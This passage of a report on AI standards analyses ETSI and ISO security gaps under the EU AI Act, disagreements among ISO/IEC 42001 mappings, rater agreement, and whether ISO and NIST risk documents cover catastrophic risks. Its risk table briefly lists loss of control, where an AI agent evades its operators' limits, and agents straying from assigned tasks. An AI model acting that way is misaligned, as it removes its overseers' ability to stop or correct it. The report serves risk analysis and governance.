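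The scope also limits the conclusions, because ISO/IEC or JTC 21 may have a document where ETSI has none. ETSI had not started any projects to answer the Commission's standardisation request, which went to CEN and CENELEC. A JTC 21 working group handles the security part of the request, and ETSI's experts can attend its meetings under a cooperation agreement. JTC 21 could also cite ETSI's specifications in its own standards, which may be the quickest way for ETSI's work to gain legal effect.

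| | ENISA, 2023 | JRC, 2023 | ETSI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the Act | Draft | Commission's proposal | Final text of 2024 |
| What it examines | Published and planned standards from ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI | The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 | ETSI's own documents and projects |
| Method | Experts compare standards with security goals and with the draft's requirements | High-level analysis leading to guiding principles | Mapping from articles to documents and back |
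| Main result for security | General standards go part of the way; metrics, tests, traceability and assessors' competence need work | The duty applies to the whole system | Seven of 13 baseline principles relate to Article 15; metrics are at an early stage |
| Main limit | No measure of how much of each requirement is covered | An analyst still has to match standards to the duty | Self-assessment that leaves out most other bodies' work |

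None of the three quantifies the security gap. Ratings can look more exact without being more informative. For example, a table in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates approaches to AI security on eight dimensions, mostly with words such as "partial", "no" and "broad". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the machine learning principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre get the same rating on seven dimensions, and on the eighth one is rated "guidance" and the other "principles". These ratings don't help a provider decide which document would better protect its training data.

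The researchers made the table for a different purpose, to show the need for their own framework, which turns risk assessment into rules that a computer can run. They criticise existing frameworks as "primarily normative", meaning that these set expectations without such rules. In standards, though, normative text is what an analyst hopes to find. Readers should check what "gap" refers to before using a rating of this kind. Here it means a lack of executable rules, and a framework could have that gap while covering every attack in Article 15.

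### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include software and connected devices. It applies in full from 11 December 2027 (Chia 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). In 2023, when the law was still a proposal, ENISA expected it to affect the need for AI standards.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system that is also a product under that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as that law requires, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Article 12 does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

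The third condition stops a manufacturer from using the Cyber Resilience Act to avoid addressing AI-specific attacks. The maker of the emergency-call system couldn't rely on strong passwords and prompt updates if it had ignored poisoned training data. It would still need evidence about poisoning, so a gap in AI security standards remains a problem under both laws. Article 15 applies to such a system from 2 December 2027, nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full.

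The JRC's *Cyber security standards* page describes the mapping of standards that the JRC and ENISA published for this law in April 2024. For each requirement, they identified the most relevant existing standards, analysed how much of the requirement these covered and pointed out possible gaps. This requirement-by-requirement approach makes the mapping closer to a full gap analysis than ENISA's 2023 work.

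An AI provider can use the mapping to find standards for the ordinary parts of its system, such as updates and access control. The mapping doesn't show that these standards cover Article 15, because it tests them against the Cyber Resilience Act, whose general requirements don't list the attacks Article 15 names.

The new standards for that law raise a similar issue. Draft slides from STAN4CR, an EU-funded project supporting their development, describe two general standards. One deals with 13 specific requirements and links security objectives to a catalogue. The other requires a risk management process and serves as a catch-all, because the 13 requirements don't cover every risk. Manipulated inputs would probably fall mainly under the catch-all, since the caller who plays a misleading sound hasn't stolen a password or altered a file. Whether the manufacturer deals with the attack would then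 depend on whether its own risk assessment includes it.

The Commission also asked for standards for particular types of product. According to the CRA Guide, which cites the Commission, there should be 26, due by 30 October 2026. These standards could be more precise about attacks on a given product, but they will help with Article 15 only where they cover the product's AI.

AI systems certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. In 2023, ENISA noted that nobody had yet officially requested a certification scheme for AI. It was also unclear how the Cybersecurity Act's three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high) would correspond to the AI Act's requirements.

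### The security gaps in late 2026

In October 2026, JTC 21 was still developing the cybersecurity standard the Commission had requested, but other documents had narrowed several of the gaps from 2023.

| Gap in 2023 | Later work | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms for attacks | ETSI TS 104 050 (2025) | Defines AI threats, with terms aligned to those of CEN and ISO |
| Guidance on applying general security standards | ETSI TR 104 030 (2025) | Applies general security controls to AI, but contains no requirements |
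| Security requirements specific to AI | ETSI TS 104 223 (2025) and EN 304 223 (2026) | Set requirements, without a presumption of conformity |
| Traceability of data and models | ETSI TR 104 032 (2024) and TR 104 048 (2025) | Reports, supported by principles on assets and the supply chain in TS 104 223 |
| Metrics and tests | ETSI TR 104 066 (2024) | Discusses security testing, but ETSI still described metrics as an emerging topic in 2025 |

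The ETSI baseline shows the clearest progress. Providers can already use it to organise their security work, and assessors can check its requirements. ETSI notes that the baseline's principle on secure design explains what developers and operators must do in much more detail than the Act. Providers will still have to show how each measure meets Article 15, because the baseline has no Z annex linking its measures to that article.

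ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems. When ENISA reviewed it in 2023, it was at the preparatory stage and was meant to explain the consequences of these threats and how to detect and reduce them. ENISA wanted this kind of guidance. But the standard is designed as guidance, so JTC 21 would have to turn the relevant advice into requirements before it could support a presumption of conformity.

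After its March 2023 analysis, ENISA also produced practical guidance that describes three layers of good practice: general cybersecurity, AI-specific measures, and sector-specific measures. National authorities and AI companies can use the layers to identify which measures they have and which are missing. A provider can follow the layers in order, putting basic protection in place before turning to less mature defences against poisoning.

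Competence in AI security remains a weak point. In an opinion paper published by ENISA (2025), the agency's advisory group recommended specialised training and exercises on AI threats for cybersecurity professionals, and a roadmap for including AI in cybersecurity education. Training can produce better assessors, but a competence standard would also give authorities a common way to decide who is qualified.

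The systems for reporting security flaws also need work. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) explains that CVE and CWE, the established lists of vulnerabilities and weaknesses, suit fixed faults in code but are a poor fit for problems that arise from data or from a model's changing behaviour. If false labels cause the emergency-call system to rank one estate last, there may be no faulty line of code to report or repair. The paper calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities and for severity scores that reflect how AI systems behave. By May 2025, ETSI had started work on a common way to describe AI incidents, which it linked to the Act's rules on monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents.

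AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have expanded what security standards need to cover. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists AI security standards as something to be established, and ranks this seventh among its priorities for cost-effectiveness. It says the standards should cover limits on what an AI agent may do, whether the agent keeps to its assigned task, and how agents communicate with one another. Older documents touch on some of this. For example, a 2024 ETSI report considers trust and communication between AI agents, but it gives recommendations instead of requirements.

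A gap analysis based only on the attacks of 2023 would miss much of this. Suppose the emergency-call system becomes an agent that can also send ambulances and exchange messages with hospital systems. A false message from one of those systems could send an ambulance to the wrong place, even if the training data, the model and the original call were sound. The analyst would need to look for requirements on which messages the agent may trust and which actions need a dispatcher's approval.

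## Why mappings of the same standard disagree

People can compare the same standard with the same articles of the Act and reach very different conclusions. Consultants, software vendors, academics and standards experts have all compared ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, with the Act, and several looked closely at Article 17 on quality management or Article 9 on risk management. They mostly agree on what the standard contains, but not on how to compare it with a law.

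### Verdicts on ISO/IEC 42001

The most generous assessments come from companies that sell help with compliance. Braidwood, in *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act*, estimates that the standard covers roughly 70–80% of the requirements for high-risk systems and calls it an excellent foundation. ControlForge's *EU AI Act ↔ ISO 42001 mapping* finds that Clauses 4 to 10, the main body of the standard, cover most of Article 17, the Act's quality management duty, except for incident reporting, communication with authorities and accountability. Bastion matches the same duty with the "entire management system framework".

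Academic papers from 2024 and early 2025 give mixed assessments of the standard. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) says it provides essential elements for meeting Articles 9 and 17 but doesn't directly address specific EU requirements. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) recommends it for general orientation, but quotes an assessment that it is "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act".

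Later assessments from people close to European standards work are stricter. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. A JTC 21 task group reviews the newsletter, but the newsletter carries a disclaimer that it is not binding and does not state official positions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls ISO/IEC 42001 "structurally unsuited" to replace the European standard. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, point out that ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system and does not set technical specifications for individual AI systems. A certificate therefore doesn't automatically mean that a company complies with the Act.

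Some of these verdicts are compatible. Braidwood and the newsletter could both be right, since a standard that covers 75% of the requirements leaves some uncovered. The same standard could also be a good foundation for compliance and a poor substitute for the European standard. The disagreement is clearer in the clauses that each mapping matches to Article 17. Dhiman and The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* provide two more mappings to compare.

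| Mapping | Parts of ISO/IEC 42001 matched with Article 17 |
|---|---|
| Bastion | The whole management system |
| ControlForge | Clauses 4 to 10, with three exceptions |
| Dhiman | Clauses 4 and 5, and the governance controls in Annex A |
| The Art of Service | Control A.3.2 on AI roles and responsibilities, among the matches shown without an account |

ControlForge treats accountability as missing from the standard, while The Art of Service matches Article 17 with the control on roles and responsibilities. Article 17 requires the provider to set out who is responsible for every aspect of quality management listed in the article. The control covers the same topic, but a company could define AI roles without assigning anyone to, say, incident reports. Whether this counts as a match depends on how strict the analyst is.

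### What counts as a match

An analyst can accept a match because two texts share a topic, because they require the same process, or because evidence of compliance with one would also prove compliance with the other. The choice matters for control A.3.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, "Reporting of concerns", which calls for a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. The Art of Service pairs this control with Article 73 of the Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include procedures for these reports.

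Suppose a company sells software that scores exams. An employee notices that it gives dyslexic students unfairly low marks and reports this through the company's internal channel. Suppose also that the fault counts as a serious incident under the Act.

| Bar for a match | What the analyst finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | Both texts concern the reporting of problems with AI | Covered |
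| Same process | The control brings the employee's concern to the company; the Act requires the company to inform an authority | Partly covered, since an internal report may be the first step |
| Same evidence | The company can show a policy and a log of concerns, but no procedure for deciding what is a serious incident, whom to notify and by when | Not covered |

Each row compares the same standard with the same law. An analyst checking the standard against all of Article 17 would find few gaps using the lowest bar and many using the highest. The highest bar is the most useful for a provider preparing for an inspection because an authority will ask for evidence.

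The Art of Service labels its rows "candidate mappings", which is a fair name for matches by topic, but a reader would be wrong to count them as coverage. The document also pairs A.3.3 with Article 87, on reporting infringements and protecting the people who report them. That match is closer, since both texts concern people who report problems. Before declaring incident reporting a gap, the analyst should read the rest of the standard, including the controls in A.8 on information for interested parties.

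Some mappings deliberately accept loose matches. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) links a set of checks in the AI development process to the Act and the NIST framework "at the level of control purpose". One row pairs a governance check during training with "human oversight; records". The table also includes environmental checks, even where the Act sets no environmental threshold. The mapping may help an engineer see why a check exists, but an analyst can't use it to find missing duties.

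Matches with Annex A are also weak because each organisation chooses which of the annex's 38 controls to apply and records its choice in a Statement of Applicability. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate with different controls in place. A crosswalk that relies on A.3.3 holds only if the company has chosen to apply that control. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the European standard may not leave this kind of selection to the provider.

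### Whose risk, and what is assessed

Verdicts on Article 9 also depend on what the analyst means by risk. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on inspecting medical devices with AI, distinguishes two traditions. ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, is based on ISO Guide 51 and concerns product safety, while ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, is based on ISO Guide 73 and takes the broader view of enterprise risk management. According to the paper, their different scopes and terms are likely to make them hard to align, but not incompatible.

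Analysts can disagree about whether clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, on the organisation's risk assessment, matches Article 9. An analyst with a product safety background looks for a duty to protect people from the product, and may consider the clause a weak match. Someone used to enterprise risk sees a familiar cycle of identifying, assessing and treating risks, and may accept it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* bases its strict verdict on the difference between risk to the organisation and risk to people, but it overstates that difference. As Dhiman notes, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment where a system could greatly affect individuals, groups or society. Bastion's match for Article 9 includes the related controls in Annex A.5.

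The impact assessment improves the match, but the exam software company, like the employer with the hiring tool, could still document the harm and accept it under its own risk criteria. An analyst could reasonably mark risk identification as covered and the duty to reduce risks as missing.

Another common objection is that the certificate covers an organisation, while the Act regulates products. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, concludes that companies seeking certification to comply with the Act are solving the wrong problem. The objection is strong for Article 9, which requires risk management for each high-risk system, but weaker for Article 17, which requires an organisation-wide system of procedures. The European standard, EN 18286, also applies to organisations.

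The two standards differ more in what their procedures are meant to achieve. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN explains that quality can be understood as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. Smith says this surprises people unfamiliar with quality management for regulatory purposes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor might find that the exam software company follows its AI policy, reviews it every year and corrects mistakes. Under EN 18286, the auditor would also have to check whether the company's procedures ensure that the software meets the Act's requirements.

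ISO/IEC 42001 covers more than Article 17 in one respect. *Navigating the EU AI Act* observes that a manufacturer can't limit its AI policies to the inspection of devices. The policies must also account for other uses, such as language models that help write documents and tools that predict supply chain problems. Many of these uses are not high-risk under the Act, so covering them may be good management but doesn't close a gap between the standard and Article 17.

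### The direction of the mapping

The Art of Service starts from the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and looks for related articles in the Act, while Bastion starts from the Act's requirements and looks for related clauses in the standard, so their results measure different things. Suppose an analyst finds a related article for 34 of the 38 controls, or 89%. Most of the controls then have something to do with the Act, but all 34 could relate to the same nine of the 13 aspects of quality management in Article 17, leaving four with no match.

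A mapping that starts from the standard has no row for a legal duty the standard omits. For example, if ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing on contact with national authorities, a table of its controls won't show the omission. Finding such gaps therefore requires starting from the law.

Starting from the standard is better for finding where it requires more than the law. ControlForge finds ISO/IEC 42001 more specific than the Act on AI policy, because the Act assumes that a provider has a policy and doesn't prescribe its structure. ControlForge advises companies to follow the stricter text on each topic. This is practical for a company that wants to meet both, but the standard's extra detail on policy can't make up for a missing incident procedure.

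The size of the units also affects the score for Article 17, as it does for Article 9(2). *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* counts 13 aspects in Article 17. If ControlForge's three exceptions are the only aspects missing, ISO/IEC 42001 covers 10 of 13, or 77%. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the same article into four checks based on ISO 9001: quality policy, control of documents, internal audits and continuous improvement. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO 9001, so it would probably pass all four and score 100%. None of the four checks specifically covers incident reporting or contact with authorities.

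The paper aimed to help people verify AI systems, so this is not a criticism of its checks. Braidwood's range of 70–80% includes 77%, but it refers to all the requirements for high-risk systems, so the two figures don't support each other.

### Versions

The text of ISO/IEC 42001 has not changed since 2023, but the documents it is compared with have. Part of *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* refers to a 2023 version of Article 9. Smith reports that in May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, said ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final text. Braidwood's crosswalk dates from June 2026, a month before the European Union published the regulation amending the Act. ControlForge's title refers to August 2026, the old date for the high-risk requirements.

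Analysts used to compare ISO/IEC 42001 directly with Article 17, which is short and general. They can now also compare it with EN 18286, a standard written to meet that article. The second comparison will probably find more gaps because EN 18286 is more detailed. But a gap against EN 18286 is not necessarily a gap against Article 17, since the standard describes one way to comply and the article may allow others.

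Analysts who used a draft of EN 18286 should check it against the published standard, because descriptions of the two versions' scope differ. The ETUC newsletter says the draft covers the definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement of a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's official description of the published standard leaves out "improvement". The draft had a clause on improvement (10.3), as does ISO/IEC 42001, so older crosswalks may pair them. The shorter description doesn't prove that the clause was removed or changed.

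The name of the international standard may change as well. The ETUC newsletter reports that ISO/IEC 42001 was out for enquiry from November 2025 to February 2026 for direct adoption as a European standard. If CEN and CENELEC adopt it, it will get an EN number but will cover no more of Article 17 than it does now.

### Who made the mapping

Braidwood heads a vendor, GLACIS, and writes for companies that want to use their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates towards compliance. These companies would welcome a high figure. The Art of Service offers automated gap analysis and mappings for 686 frameworks, so it benefits from showing many connections between frameworks. Modulos has a reason to be strict, because a company that learns its certificate is not enough may look for other tools.

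Standards experts have interests too. The newsletter's verdict comes from people in or close to the committee that wrote EN 18286, a standard that would be harder to justify if ISO/IEC 42001 were sufficient. Academics may favour their own frameworks, which they often introduce by listing the faults of existing ones.

A verdict can be right even when whoever reached it has an interest in the result. Anyone can read the Act to check Modulos's point that it regulates AI systems. A coverage percentage is harder to check, so readers should accept it only if they can see the individual judgements behind it.

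Counting verdicts can also overstate the evidence, because they may not be independent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the JTC 21 newsletter in support of its view, and Smith co-wrote the paper, so the paper, the newsletter and Smith's article are not three separate findings. The paper's reasons still deserve attention, but they need checking against the two standards.

### Measuring agreement between raters

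An analyst can find out how much a mapping depends on personal judgement by asking two people to rate the same requirements separately. Suppose they judge whether ISO/IEC 42001 covers each of 20 requirements from Articles 9 and 17. Rater A finds 12 covered, rater B finds 10 covered, and they agree on 14.

| | B: covered | B: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: covered | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: not covered | 2 | 6 | 8 |
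| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

observed agreement = (8 + 6) ÷ 20 = 0.70

The raters would often agree by luck, so an agreement of 70% is weaker evidence than it seems. Rater A answers "covered" 60% of the time and rater B 50% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "covered" for 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the requirements and "not covered" for 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, so they would still agree on 50%.

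chance agreement = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50

Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters did better than chance, as a share of the most they could have done:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The raters achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. That is too low to justify publishing one person's verdicts as if anyone else would reach the same ones.

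Kappa is especially useful when raters find nearly everything covered. Suppose two raters each find 18 of 20 requirements covered, and only one of the two gaps each reports is the same. They agree on 18 requirements, or 90%, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. A generous mapping can therefore have high raw agreement even though the raters disagree about where the gaps are.

With only 20 requirements, the rough 95% confidence interval for kappa in the first example runs from about 0 to 0.80, so the raters might agree little more often than they would by chance, or quite well. With 200 requirements and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.27 to 0.53. Articles 9 and 17 may not contain 200 separate duties, so an analyst who studies only these articles should publish the table of verdicts along with kappa.

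High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. If both raters count any clause on the same topic as coverage, they can agree perfectly and both overlook the missing incident procedure. The disputed requirements are often more useful than the agreement score. Rater A alone found four requirements covered. If A matched all four by topic, the raters could agree on a stricter test and judge them again.

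No published mapping of ISO/IEC 42001 to the Act seems to report a kappa. Dhiman was the sole author of his comparison and gives no figure for agreement with a second rater. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* calls its crosswalk illustrative and aims only to match purposes. Even the JRC, whose reviewers read the IEEE documents in pairs, published only the verdicts they agreed on. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the differences between published mappings would remain if they all used the same threshold for a match.

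### Why crosswalks are still useful

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already has some of what Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires, such as controlled documents and assigned roles. A crosswalk between the two helps the company find these and avoid paying to create them again. ISACA, a professional body, recommends pairing the standard with the Act so that companies can turn legal duties into everyday operations.

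*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* suggests that companies already managing information security under ISO/IEC 27001 start by sorting controls into existing ones that already deal with AI risks, existing ones that need additions, and new ones for risks that AI introduces. This gives them a list of tasks, which a coverage percentage would not. The exam software company, for example, might keep its access controls, extend its supplier checks to training data, and add a test for manipulated answers.

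Even JTC 21 has written a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. One annex in its draft of EN 18286 shows how the clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001, and another does the same for ISO 9001. Smith adds that notes in the draft help companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001. The standard also lets companies build its requirements into their existing quality management systems. The committee could therefore reject ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute and still want companies to reuse the work they had done for it.

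In 2026, academics also tried to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the Act in a single structure. Butt and colleagues did this for AI in transport. Dhiman's more general version groups the three documents' contents into eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight, and links each shared control to its sources.

Dhiman describes four steps for a company:

1. List its AI systems and record the legal risk class of each.
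2. Write a common set of controls for each class.
3. Decide which documents and test results will serve as evidence for all three frameworks.
4. Operate the controls and update them when the law or the systems change.

In his example of a credit-scoring system, the same model documentation, bias tests, decision logs and fundamental rights assessment support certification, internal management and legal compliance.

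His most useful safeguard is to keep the three judgements of risk separate. A bank might measure the remaining risk of its credit-scoring system under the NIST framework and find it low. The system is still high-risk under the Act, so the bank must meet Articles 9 to 15. If the bank averaged the judgements or kept only the latest one, it could wrongly conclude that those articles don't apply.

It is still uncertain how much work these structures save. Butt and colleagues calculated a reduction in evidence in their transport case, but Dhiman has not yet tested his structure on real companies. He proposes to measure how much duplicated work it removes and how many gaps it finds. Both structures have eight domains. Dhiman describes his as independently derived, but he cites Butt and colleagues when explaining why his domains should remain stable, so the similarity is weak evidence that eight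 is the right number.

Dhiman's structure can help the exam software company find its log of concerns and build an incident procedure from it, but the company still has to write the steps for notifying the authority.

### A checklist for judging a mapping

- **Versions:** look for the edition of the standard and the date of the legal text. A mapping to the Act from before July 2026 needs checking.
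- **Direction:** a search for gaps should start from the law and list every duty, including those with no match.
- **Bar for a match:** find out whether the analyst required the same topic, the same process or the same evidence.
- **Clause numbers:** read a few of the matched clauses. Check that they contain requirements and that a company can't opt out of them.
- **Risk:** for Article 9, check whether the clause protects the people whom the system affects or only the organisation's objectives.
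- **Thing assessed:** check whether the standard requires evidence about each AI system or only about the organisation.
- **Agreement:** look for a second rater, the number of requirements, and the table of verdicts behind any kappa.
- **Interest and independence:** find out what the mapper sells or has written, and whether the mapping repeats someone else's verdict.
- **Most serious duties:** choose the two or three duties whose failure would do the most harm, and compare the standard with the law on those directly.

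## Whether ISO/IEC and NIST risk documents cover catastrophic risks

To measure standards against catastrophic risks, an analyst uses a list of dangers instead of legal articles and asks whether a company that followed the standards would look for each danger, judge it sensibly and act on it. The five most important documents here are ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile.

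### Building the list of risks

The analyst has to write a list of risks or borrow one. Possible sources include developers' safety policies, the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, incident reports and academic taxonomies. These sources sort risks differently, and some mix causes with harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates the source of a risk from the event and its consequences. An analyst can do the same, as the table does for four frontier AI risks, using invented events.

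| Risk | Event to check for | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | A model helps someone without scientific training to plan and make a weapon | Mass deaths |
| Large cyberattacks | Criminals use a model to break into many hospitals' systems at once | Deaths and long disruption |
| Loss of control | An AI agent evades its operators' limits and they can't stop it | Depends on what the agent can reach |
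| Automated AI research | Models improve their successors faster than people can test them | Makes the other three harder to prevent |

Writing down the event prevents false matches. A requirement to protect a developer's own servers would match the heading "cyber risk", but it does little for a hospital that criminals attack with the developer's model. The table also shows that automated AI research is a cause of harm, so an analyst who lists only harms will leave it out.

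Whether a gap analysis finds that a document covers catastrophic risks can depend on which list of risks the analysis uses. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, describes 12 risk areas. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another includes offensive cyber operations. None covers loss of control or automated AI research.

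Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, also discuss disinformation campaigns and correlated failures, in which an AI system used in many sectors fails in all of them together. The profile mentions both. Its score therefore depends on which of these risks the analyst includes:

| List | Risks on the list | Risks the profile mentions | Share |
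|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| The four risks in the first table | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Those four, plus disinformation and correlated failures | 6 | 4 | 67% |

As with legal requirements, an analyst should choose the list of risks before reading the documents and give a reason for each entry. These percentages also count only mentions, and a document can mention a risk without recommending or requiring tests for it. The analyst should therefore record separately what each document mentions, what it requires and what it leaves to the user.

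### The ISO and ISO/IEC documents

ISO 31000 describes a risk management process that any organisation can apply to any of its activities. The organisation sets the scope and its risk criteria, identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, compares them with the criteria and treats those it finds unacceptable. A model developer could use the process for biological misuse, but could also use it only for ordinary business risks such as late payments.

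Ziosi and colleagues also point out that "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 includes accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else, neither of which reduces the harm. For example, a developer could insure itself against lawsuits from people hurt in a cyberattack on hospitals. This would lower the developer's own risk but leave the hospitals in as much danger as before. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety in standards, uses the narrower term "risk reduction", meaning making harm less likely or less severe.

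ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the ISO 31000 risk management process to AI. Ziosi and colleagues say that it and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Risk management usually begins with the system's intended use. A company can identify most of the relevant dangers of a fraud detector this way, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its most dangerous uses are ones the developer never intended.

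Of the five documents, only ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can certify against, including requirements for risk assessment and impact assessment. Dhiman reports that Annex C lists sources of AI risk such as model drift (a change in performance over time) and a lack of explainability. These are problems with how a system works, and a model without them could still help someone make a pathogen.

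A biological attack fits more naturally in the impact assessment because it would greatly affect society, but the assessors first have to think of it. Dhiman adds that the standard doesn't define which risks are unacceptable, which instead depends on context, contracts or the law. A developer could therefore assess a dangerous capability thoroughly and still find no limit in the standard at which it must withhold the model.

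### When NIST says development should stop

NIST's framework groups its advice under four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying risks in context), Measure (assessing them) and Manage (dealing with them). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening section, covers harm to society, the environment and the planet as well as to organisations. NIST's definition of risk therefore clearly includes harm outside the organisation, unlike ISO 31000's.

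The same section contains the five documents' strongest passage on catastrophic risk, which goes further than advice to test or document a danger. If an AI system presents unacceptable risks, for example because catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently.

The passage is only a recommendation, and the section doesn't define "catastrophic" or explain what counts as managing a risk sufficiently. "Present" is also ambiguous. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a cautious developer might decide that a catastrophic risk is present whenever there is any real chance of mass deaths, while another might decide this only when tests show that the chance is high. The cautious developer would stop work on a model that the other would release, and both could claim to follow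 the framework.

NIST also states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. It says organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no established guidelines exist. NIST acknowledges that until people agree on how to set tolerances, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable in some contexts. Catastrophic risk from frontier AI may well be one of them.

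The detailed actions have the same weakness. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), Map 1.1 includes possible effects on society and the planet, so a developer that applies it fully should consider more than its own losses. But under Map 1.5 the organisation determines its own risk tolerance, and under Measure 2.6 it has to demonstrate only that the remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. A developer that sets a high tolerance can pass this test with a dangerous model. Users may also choose which categories of action to apply, so a developer may leave out Map 1.1.

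### The Generative AI Profile

The 2024 profile, which applies the framework to generative AI, is more specific about weapons than the framework's opening section. NIST says language models could make it easier to analyse or combine public information about biological and chemical threats, especially for people without scientific training. It also discusses specialised AI tools that might help design new harmful agents. It suggests monitoring both the tools' ability to assist weapons planning and their access to relevant data and equipment.

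But the profile covers only risks for which evidence already existed. NIST explicitly excludes speculative risks from more advanced future systems, which helps explain why loss of control and automated AI research are missing. On weapons, NIST cites research that found language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. That finding applies to the models of the time, and analysts shouldn't use it to judge a model from 2026.

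The evidence rule keeps speculation out of official guidance, but it works badly for catastrophic risks. Strong evidence that a model can help kill thousands of people may emerge only after someone has used it to do so. Tests of dangerous capabilities can provide earlier evidence, so a profile could recommend them without stating that the danger is already real.

Dhiman counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile. They mainly cover the four subjects NIST's working group considered: governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. Testing before release could help with every risk in the first table if the developer tests for the right things.

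An analyst who reads only the profile may also miss other NIST work. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that, on the day the profile appeared, NIST published draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute on reducing risks from generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Dual-use models are general models that people could also use to cause serious harm. An analyst who concludes that NIST ignores a risk should therefore state which NIST documents they read.

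The table summarises the five documents. Four contain only guidance, so the middle column shows what they recommend.

| Document | What it names | What it requires or recommends | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Risks to an organisation's objectives, of any kind | Recommends a process to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks | Which risks to look for, the objectives and the criteria |
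| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risks, mainly from narrow systems | Recommends the ISO 31000 process, adapted to AI | The risk criteria and how far to look beyond intended uses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sources of AI risk such as model drift and lack of explainability | Requires a risk assessment, and an impact assessment where the potential impact is high | What counts as unacceptable, unless a law or contract decides |
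| NIST framework, 2023 | Catastrophic risks as a group; harm to society and the planet | Recommends stopping development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present | What "catastrophic" means, the risk tolerance and which actions to apply |
| NIST profile, 2024 | 12 areas, including weapons and offensive cyber operations | Suggests actions such as testing before release | Risk tolerance, and speculative risks from future systems |

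An analyst who counts only normative text can consider only ISO/IEC 42001 and has to exclude the NIST passage on stopping development. An analyst who also accepts guidance would find that catastrophic risk appears in the NIST documents, but mostly without tests or limits. Analysts should state which kinds of text they counted.

### Revisions in 2026

No new edition of the main documents had changed this result by autumn 2026. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is under revision. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice about one source of changes, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics is among the four risks in the first table, but an analyst who also counts large disinformation campaigns may find less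 coverage of them in the revised framework.

In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile that will guide operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water suppliers, in using AI. The profile could reduce the damage from AI failures in these services, but it is not meant for developers whose models an attacker might use against them.

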